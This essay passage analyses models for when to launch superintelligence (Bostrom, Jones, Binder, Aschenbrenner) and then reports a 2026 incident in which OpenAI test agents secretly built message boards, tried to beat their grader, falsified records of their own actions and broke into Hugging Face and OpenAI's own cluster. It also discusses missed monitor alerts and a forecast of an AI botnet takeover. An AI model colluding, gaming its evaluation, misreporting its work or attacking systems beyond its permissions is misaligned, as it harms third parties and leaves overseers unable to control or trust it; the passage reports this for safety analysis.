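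| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A short wait is enough when safety research is very fast, but when it is very slow, waiting is rarely worth the deaths because it reduces the risk so little. With no progress at all, s is zero and the threshold returns to 97%. Waiting for decades makes sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow but not useless.

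One simplification makes the model overstate how many people would die during a delay. An m0 of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Forty years is a reasonable average for remaining life, but the model spreads deaths evenly over that time, when most would come towards the end. With the actual death rate, the threshold in the example would be about 6% instead of 19%, and the wait about 20 years instead of nine and a half. The right answer is somewhere in between, because people alive today will die at a faster rate as they get older, but the error is still large and always favours an earlier launch.

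### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements, and the same example (a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year) shows what each one does.

The first is a discount rate, which gives less weight to years that are further away. At 3% a year, which Bostrom calls medium, the wait grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Discounting has an even bigger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the shorter one, so the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure, the paper's most famous, therefore depends on people caring as much about a year of life in the thirtieth century as about next year.

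If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Even an infinitely better life would leave a wait of about three and a half years, because people first have to survive the launch to enjoy it. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

The last refinement is risk aversion. Bostrom values x years of life at x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), so each extra year adds less than the one before. He takes γ = 0.26 from studies in health economics, which raises the wait to 8.4 years. This is mild caution, since someone with that γ would accept a coin flip between immediate death and a bit more than two and a half times as much life. Bostrom thinks few people would flip a coin to double their remaining years, and it would be surprising if many would do it for two and a half times as many. If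 people are more cautious than γ = 0.26 implies, they should wait longer.

The risk remaining at launch barely depends on the starting risk. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to about 21%, whether it began at 50% or 99%. If safety research halves the risk each year, the launch takes place at about 4%. Anyone who accepts the model therefore has a strong reason to speed up safety research, whatever they think about speeding up AI.

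### Who should want an early launch

The best time to launch differs widely from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old's yearly risk of death is already as low as it would be after a successful launch in the model. In the basic version of the model, which leaves out discounting and improvements in quality of life, such a person loses nothing by waiting another year, and the launch becomes safer. For someone with a 10% chance of dying this year, the threshold in the example is about 50%, so this person should want to launch immediately. Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch.

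Many theories of public policy give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, a position called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, since the sick and the old are badly off and can't wait for better odds of success. He also discusses a view that would favour a later launch, which he calls the "full cup". It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The old would then gain little from a successful launch, while the young would lose the most if it failed.

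Bostrom rejects this view because people associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that a thousand extra years would be worth a large risk to a child.

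### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, superintelligence is ready to launch and safety research proceeds at a constant rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a more elaborate model. Phase 1 of this model lasts until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not distinguish precisely from superintelligence. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having the system and deploying it widely.

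Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of phase 2, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first two stages remove almost half of the risk in 1.3 years.

If AGI were available today and the initial risk were 5%, the best pause would be 3.6 months. It would be 1.3 years at a risk of 20%, and 6.3 years at 80%. With the slower rate for the third stage, the best pause at an initial risk of 50% is also 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is 26%. Each of these pauses ends when one of the assumed stages ends, so their lengths reflect Bostrom's guesses about how long rapid progress would last. He presents the stages as scenarios and gives no data to support the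 rates.

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten phase 1. Suppose AGI is five years away by default and safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. At a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan is best because a year of research on the real system achieves more than a year of preparation.

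The best length for a pause also depends on how the death rate changes during it. If AI just short of AGI makes the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, the pause should be shorter. An effective treatment for ageing would justify a longer one. If it became clear that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a very safe launch. He doesn't estimate the likelihood of such a treatment without superintelligence, which is a serious omission because it could matter more than any of his refinements.

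In the final model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The starting risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. The best plan is then to keep working until the results are good enough to launch, instead of setting a launch date in advance.

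Tests do not always make the launch safer. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results justify launching sooner. Both changes are improvements by the model's standard, though the gain in value is never more than 4%.

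The tests also have to measure the danger, but a system that recognises a test could behave well until after the launch. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström points to growing evidence that current AI systems are beginning to develop this kind of situational awareness. If dangerous systems are especially good at passing, a run of good results could make a dangerous system seem safe to launch.

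### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. If it exempts national security, research may move from companies to the military. If it stops training but not progress in chips and algorithms, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends. The pause may also never end, since the people in charge can always find a reason to put off the launch for another year.

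Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause requires no new enforcement authority and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months.

A government moratorium could last longer, with a greater risk of bureaucracy, military control and abuse of power. An international ban could stop governments from exempting their own military projects, but only if compliance could be verified effectively. It might also become permanent or require oppressive enforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposed ban Bostrom opposes, think superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify such a ban. Bostrom is more sympathetic to a limited agreement. For example, if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors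 checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

### Why an explosion makes the plan harder to follow

An intelligence explosion would be an extreme way of being swift to harbor. Whether Bostrom's reasoning supports one depends almost entirely on whether anyone could then stop. The table below uses his numbers to check this. It gives average remaining life in years, calculated from the formula for E(t) with a starting risk of 50%, phase 1 progress of 5% a year, and the rates above for the first two stages of phase 2.

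| | Pause of 1.3 years | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| AGI now | 1,002 | 700 |
| AGI in five years | 960 | 762 |

The calculation supports acceleration if people can pause at the end, because getting AGI now is then better than getting it in five years by about 40 years of life. Under the same assumptions but without a pause, it supports delay, because getting AGI in five years is better by about 60 years of life.

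An explosion makes that pause especially hard, because the pressure to continue would be greatest when the plan requires everyone to stop. At the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' central estimate, a rival who kept working would make three years' worth of today's progress during a pause of 3.6 months, and thirteen years' worth during a pause of 1.3 years. A developer with a lead of a few months could hardly take even the shorter pause without losing its lead.

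The model also places all the risk of an AI catastrophe at launch. During an intelligence explosion, developers would already be using their most capable systems for internal research, so people could lose control before anyone decided to deploy them. The rapid safety progress of phase 2 is also uncertain, because much of it would come from the system whose alignment was still in doubt.

Bostrom also fears that a sudden leap after a pause would leave society no time to learn from weaker systems. Ord has the same worry about an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's argument therefore supports creating a reliable way of stopping before hurrying.

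### Is a 97% risk acceptable?

Many readers recoiled from the 97% figure. In the discussion after the paper was published, one pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second plan monstrous, and the reader argued that the first may be even worse, because under the second the surviving 3% could have descendants.

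Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy at risks up to 97%, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He said the later models exist because life expectancy isn't all that matters. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, and that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

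The first part of the reply is fair, since even a 3% discount rate lowers the threshold to 44%. But in many cases launching is still optimal in the later models at risks of around 20%, and the reader's comparison applies there too. Killing one person in five to give the others very long lives would also be monstrous. That may be because killing people differs from risking their lives, but none of the models includes this distinction. Anyone who relies on it accepts that life-years alone can't determine when to launch.

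### Children, humanity's survival and consent

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He added that AI could also help people understand the world. He thought the wish for humanity to survive belonged in the separate analysis that he had put off.

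That last answer is the weakest. If people alive today want humanity to continue, extinction would frustrate that wish, and a calculation about existing people should include it. If they valued humanity's survival as highly as their own 1,400 years, the wait in the worked example would grow from nine and a half years to about seventeen, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 9%.

People disagree about how strong this wish is. One participant in the discussion noted that birth rates are falling and that politics mostly concerns people alive now, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. Another replied that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe even if everyone now alive lived out a happy life.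 Both could be right, because people may care much less about distant generations than about themselves and still care enough to move the launch date by years.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) presents an earlier and simpler model of waiting than Bostrom's. In it, humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, while selfish actors should accept more. Binder concluded that better safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely, because such actors might respond by launching sooner.

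Bostrom says he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, all things considered. He regards it as part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it useful to study the parts separately. Häggström calls the passage that limits the paper to this view a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and disown it when challenged. He also thinks someone as influential as Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Kulveit similarly expected people to quote the surgery analogy without its assumptions. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

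The charge is only partly fair. The abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution shared in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), mentions the person-affecting stance. But it also states the surgery analogy without qualification, and most readers would not guess from it that the models give no weight to human extinction as such.

Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should favor an early launch more than most people do. He strongly opposes it because he cares about future generations. He suspects that ordinary people would think it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey showing the opposite. Häggström argues that overriding such preferences because people would supposedly be better off is paternalism, and that this is a poor justification for paternalism when the launch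 could kill everyone.

His main complaint is that the paper does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom had answered a related objection from Kulveit by saying that the patient still makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis can inform a choice regardless of who ought to make it. Bostrom also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it useful to know which way to nudge them.

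Bostrom's reply works as a defence of the paper, because calculating the consequences of a choice doesn't require anyone's permission, but it doesn't justify a launch. A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas a developer who launched superintelligence would also risk the life of the 20-year-old who loses nothing by waiting. A majority vote would not remove this conflict, because a vote to wait would bind people who are dying now. It would at least give both groups a say, which they don't have while a few companies set the date.

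## Charles Jones's model of faster growth against the risk of extinction

In Bostrom's calculation, nearly all of the benefit of superintelligence comes from longer lives. An intelligence explosion might also make people much richer, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much risk of extinction that would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), he imagines a planner who acts for everyone and decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everybody. He uses simple models to find out which assumptions determine whether people should shut AI down, and does not claim to know the answer.

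### The planner's trade-off

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and each year brings a chance δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c0 to c0 · e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). The planner chooses T to maximize

e^(−δT) · u(c0 · e^(gT)),

where u(c) is the utility of a year of life with consumption c, and death counts as zero. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. T is therefore more like a dose than a date.

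Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

δ · v(c) < g, with v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) · c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which is $250,000 a year for someone with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6 today. This ratio rises as people get richer, and the planner stops when it reaches g/δ.

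Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and δ at 1%, a figure he describes as made up. The planner then runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on the utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1.

The curvature γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. (Bostrom's γ did the same for extra years of life.) The constant ū makes life better than death, and Jones chooses it so that v equals 6 today. The results are:

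| γ | Years of use | Consumption grows by a factor of | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never turns the AI on, whichever γ applies. In the first year, the expected loss would be 2% of something worth six years of consumption, or 12% of a year's consumption, while growth would add only 10%. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year. Nobody can estimate the danger of a future AI system that precisely, so the 40-year result in the first row is not a guide to policy.

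### Why more wealth justifies so little risk

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If today's consumption is 1, utility at consumption c is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 now, 6.5 after one doubling and 6.75 after two. Even infinite consumption would only bring it to 7. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) explains that people need more years to enjoy what they have, rather than a fourth television.

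By the same reasoning, poorer people would accept more risk than richer people. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse even 1%. A planner who used the world's average income instead of America's would therefore run the AI for longer.

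The first model compares AI with no growth, which makes AI look better than it should. In Jones's second model, the economy grows at 2% a year without AI, and adopting AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. With γ = 2, the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth is 4.9%. For a "singularity" that delivers infinite consumption at once, it is only 7.1%. The rise in utility from 6 to 7 would justify a 14% risk on its own, but ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

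With log utility, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a γ above 1. That is a good reason to give the 33% figure little weight. Wealth alone is therefore a weak reason to want an intelligence explosion, at least for people in rich countries.

### Longer lives change the answer

An AI that could speed up growth so much might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk of extinction then rises from 4.9% to 29% for γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3.

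Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, because a person can trade one risk of death directly for another. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and the death rate adds another 1%. Halving the death rate cuts the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. In the model, that gain alone justifies accepting a 25% risk of extinction, and faster growth raises the acceptable risk by only a few percentage points.

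Like Bostrom, Jones finds that the case for taking large risks is mainly medical. His model also has the same gap as Bostrom's analysis, since mortality in it never improves without the dangerous AI. If weaker, safer systems could find many of the cures, the acceptable risk would fall towards the figures for growth alone.

The planner in the second model also has no option to wait, though Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work has reduced the risk. Houlden (2024) added pauses and safety spending to the model. After a 2025 correction to the code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

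### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) then asks how much people should pay to make AI safer if someone is going to build it anyway. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

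In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with other values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In another 33%, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. If the planner also cares about one future generation as large as today's population, the best level of spending in the baseline rises to 29.5% of GDP.

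These results look too high under Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The calculation seems to count the lost consumption from only one of the ten years of spending. Counting all ten makes the best level of spending zero in the baseline and 15.8% of GDP when the risk is 10%.

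Spending on safety would start to be worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates justify large spending on safety even without concern for future generations, but a risk of 1% would not, unless the money reduces the risk more than Jones assumes.

### The weight of future generations

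In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) takes the impersonal view and argues that safety matters far more than speed. If about ten billion people could live around each star in our supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Yet delaying technology by years or decades would lose only a small fraction of the lives that extinction would, because galaxies last for billions of years. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

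If the future would last a billion years and each year is worth the same, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth ten million years. In Bostrom's later worked example, people now alive would do best if AI were launched when the risk was about 19%. One more year of safety research would remove another 1.9 percentage points. On the impersonal view, waiting that year would gain the equivalent of 19 million years of future and lose one, so people should keep waiting.

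The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value, in a paper that Harris (2023) summarizes. Such estimates depend on humanity surviving for a very long time if it gets through the present danger. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% every year forever, humanity could expect to last only about a thousand years. Cutting the present risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of ten years, which is still long compared with the pauses that governments now discuss.

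In Jones's model, with γ = 2 and no medical benefit from AI, giving more weight to the future lowers the extinction risk worth accepting for a singularity from 7.1% to 3.1%, as one would expect. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. With fewer deaths and an unchanged birth rate, the population grows faster forever, and the planner values the extra people.

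The two results differ because Jones's planner must accept the risk now or lose the longer lives for good, whereas in *Astronomical Waste* a delay only postpones them. If a safer launch is possible later, concern for future generations favours waiting for it, and the 91% figure no longer applies.

### Binder's rule

Something has to limit the wait even on the impersonal view, because humanity could go extinct in other ways before the launch. Binder's 2021 model, which aims only to maximize the chance that humanity survives and flourishes, gives a precise rule. Let A be the probability that a launch would go well, and h the yearly chance of extinction from everything else. The probability of success is A multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch. Another year of waiting raises A by some proportion and reduces the chance of surviving until then by the proportion h. People should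 therefore wait as long as A is growing faster than h and launch when

(dA/dt)/A = h.

In words, they should launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly background hazard. If the risk of a launch, P = 1 − A, falls at a steady rate s, this becomes

P = h/(h + s).

With h = 0.1% and s = 10% a year, the launch should take place once the risk falls to about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, that means waiting 39 years. Bostrom's rule for people alive today has nearly the same form, but it uses their ordinary death rate in place of h, so it implies a much earlier launch. The difference comes from counting individual deaths during the wait, and it remains even if both rules use the same estimates of how dangerous AI is and how fast safety is improving.

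Binder's rule is very sensitive to h. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the natural extinction risk at about 0.0001% a year and, citing Ord's *The Precipice*, the risk from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 per century. If those were the only other dangers, the wait would be about 84 years and the risk at launch about 0.01%. A government that put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1% would launch after 17 years, at a risk of 9%. Engineered pandemics could make h much larger than the natural and nuclear estimates imply. The longest waits also assume that safety research keeps cutting the risk by a tenth every year for decades, which is optimistic.

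### When speed itself changes the risk

Jones sets the risk separately from the rate of growth, but an intelligence explosion might raise both. In his first model, only the ratio g/δ determines how much risk the planner accepts. If an explosion doubled growth to 20% a year and the yearly risk to 2%, people would reach the same wealth for the same total risk in half the time. If growth doubled but the risk quadrupled to 4%, the ratio would be 5, below today's v of 6, and the planner would refuse to run the AI. Whether faster growth is desirable therefore depends on whether the risk rises by a larger factor than growth does, and Jones has no data on this.

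In Gan's (2026) model, from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the pace of development and the amount of safety research determine the risk. Each month that a powerful system is in use adds some risk, and so does each step to a more capable one. Slowing down without doing more safety research adds months of exposure and leaves the risk of each step unchanged, so a delay helps only if people use it to learn how to make later systems safer.

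In Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best experts at virtually everything, and there is a 75% chance that people lose control. A company can instead devote all its computing power to safety research for a year and then follow the original development path. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after the delay it needs only an eighth of it for capability research, instead of half, and can keep the rest on safety. That reduces the risk to 8%, even if safety research is less productive than the scenario's central assumption, but customers receive 13% less value over five years.

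The 75% and the productivity of safety research both come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 8% is only as reliable as those judgments. The scenario still shows how much Jones's fixed δ leaves out, since the same AI could be an unacceptable gamble or a fairly good one depending on what its developers do first.

### The "time of perils"

Some economists argue that faster growth can make humanity safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) suggests that people live in a "time of perils", when technology is advanced enough to destroy them but they are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth raises the risk at first but gets humanity through this period sooner. If the period lasted 100 years at a yearly risk of 0.2%, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 18%. If faster growth cut it to 50 years at the same yearly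 risk, the chance would be about 10%.

In the successor to that paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) add that richer societies would choose to be safer. As people grow richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and life is worth more, so they give up more consumption to protect their lives. The same curvature in the utility function makes Jones's planner cautious. Risk could therefore rise and then fall as the economy grows. If people already live with dangerous technology, stagnation would be the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe if it never goes away.

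The argument holds only if safer technology or policy is still to come, and if whatever makes people safer speeds up too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective policies and tools improve at their own pace while dangerous technology accelerates. The acceleration can then reduce a decent chance of survival to zero. An intelligence explosion could easily be like this, because institutions would not speed up along with the software.

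The argument also works best for dangers that accumulate with time, such as the risk from existing nuclear weapons. Much of the danger from AI comes from the step to a more capable system. If each step carries a fixed risk, taking the steps sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If yearly risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, going faster increases the total. For example, if yearly risk grows with the square of the pace, going twice as fast makes each year four times as dangerous and only halves the number of years, so the total doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. That is a good argument against stopping all technology, but it gives little support to an explosion in one especially dangerous field.

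### Who the planner is

All of these models of growth and risk assume a single decision-maker who wants what is best for everyone. In a comment quoted in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that Aschenbrenner treats policy on existential risk as a collective choice by the whole world. Competing states might accept dangers that no sensible planner would, and growing richer would not necessarily stop them.

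Jones's models also assume that everyone shares in the growth, so they leave out the possibility that AI concentrates power. With γ = 2, infinite wealth for all would raise average utility from 6 to 7 and justify a 14% risk of extinction, before allowing for ordinary growth. If only a tenth of the population received that wealth and everyone else's stayed the same, average utility would rise to 6.1 and the acceptable risk would fall to 1.6%. Even that figure is too generous, because it assumes that the people who gained such an advantage would leave everyone else no worse off.

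## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face: losing control of automated work

Bostrom and Jones both treat the danger of AI as a probability in a formula, and their models don't describe how people would lose control. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence of how this could happen. The company was testing about 1,200 AI agents in isolation from one another and from the internet, but the agents found ways to communicate. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

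OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information. It also limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, so the investigation did not cover earlier incidents or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

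### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each task gives the agent a flaw in a program, which it must use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be beaten using the given flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

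OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days. It turned off some safeguards to test the agents' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in a software service that all the agents used, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

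Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and reject any flag they had not earned. The agents spent the following days trying to get past this supposed check.

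One agent with a big budget sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which passed parts of them on. Some agents persuaded others that had little budget left to sacrifice their own tasks, in all probability, by running experiments that might reveal something about the scorer. Others tried to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain false entries, though the investigators found only small and obvious trials of this. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, however long it ran.

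The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials exposed on the public internet. The next day, agents used them and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at this stage joined in.

OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly looking for clues about the scorer. If OpenAI is right, hiding the answers better would remove the agents' main motive for breaking in. But an agent that tries to influence its own grading has a reason to break into any system that might be connected to the grading.

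Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised or unethical and took part anyway, because they expected it to help the group. One hesitated to harm real infrastructure, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

### Missed warnings and a lucky stop

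OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them. OpenAI was still unaware of the attack, so this can't have been a deliberate response to it.

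Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion and that the company had detected it largely with its own AI. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the test runs after a security alert on 19 July and connected them with the attack the next day.

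OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 12 May, agents in training began leaving each other notes, and later that month an OpenAI team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the staff on call traced the alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI repaired it, which erased the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response had not understood why the agents' communication mattered, and by 8 July the agents had found a new way to send messages.

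The damage was limited. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) reports that the agents also reached five customer datasets, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in shipped software. OpenAI's own customers were unaffected.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, in which AI reads the written reasoning of other AI systems, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system was not running on these tests. The claim may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI improved them using its knowledge of the incident before it went back over the records. An alert is also useful only if people act on it, and in June they let the run continue.

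### How much control OpenAI lost

*'Warning shots' for AI*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes this as the first known case of a company losing control of its AI so badly that the AI did something that would be a serious felony if a person did it. But the loss of control did not last, because the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers and the company could stop them once it knew what they were doing.

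The incident was not an intelligence explosion, because the agents were working only to pass a test and built no better models. They interfered with each other's work and sometimes ignored requests to pause. But hundreds of them broke explicit instructions and attacked a real company without any person directing them, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice.

The agents broke into Hugging Face while running with unusually few safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but less so for an intelligence explosion, which would take place inside companies and involve unreleased models. OpenAI had left these protections out in that kind of setting.

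Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed related incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the similar cases across the industry less severe. He acknowledges that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

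This is a forecast from the head of a rival company who was arguing for a slowdown, and the July attack was far smaller. The forecast also assumes that alignment will not improve while capability does, although OpenAI is now training its models against the behaviour that caused the incident. But OpenAI could end the attack mainly because stopping the test runs stopped the agents. That would not work if agents could run on a botnet of other people's machines.

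### Why faster research makes control harder

Chan and colleagues don't measure how much skill people would lose by handing over AI research. But someone who has only approved an AI's changes to a training system may not know which oddities in its records are harmless, as an engineer who built the system would. The staff who answered the June alert had the important facts and still misjudged them. Nothing suggests that automation had eroded their skills, so the incident is weak evidence for this kind of skill loss, but it shows that an alert achieves little when people don't understand what it means.

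As the volume of work grows, people also have to rely on AI to oversee AI. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts to investigate, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading full time would need about 65 years to finish. They had six days, so they used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them.

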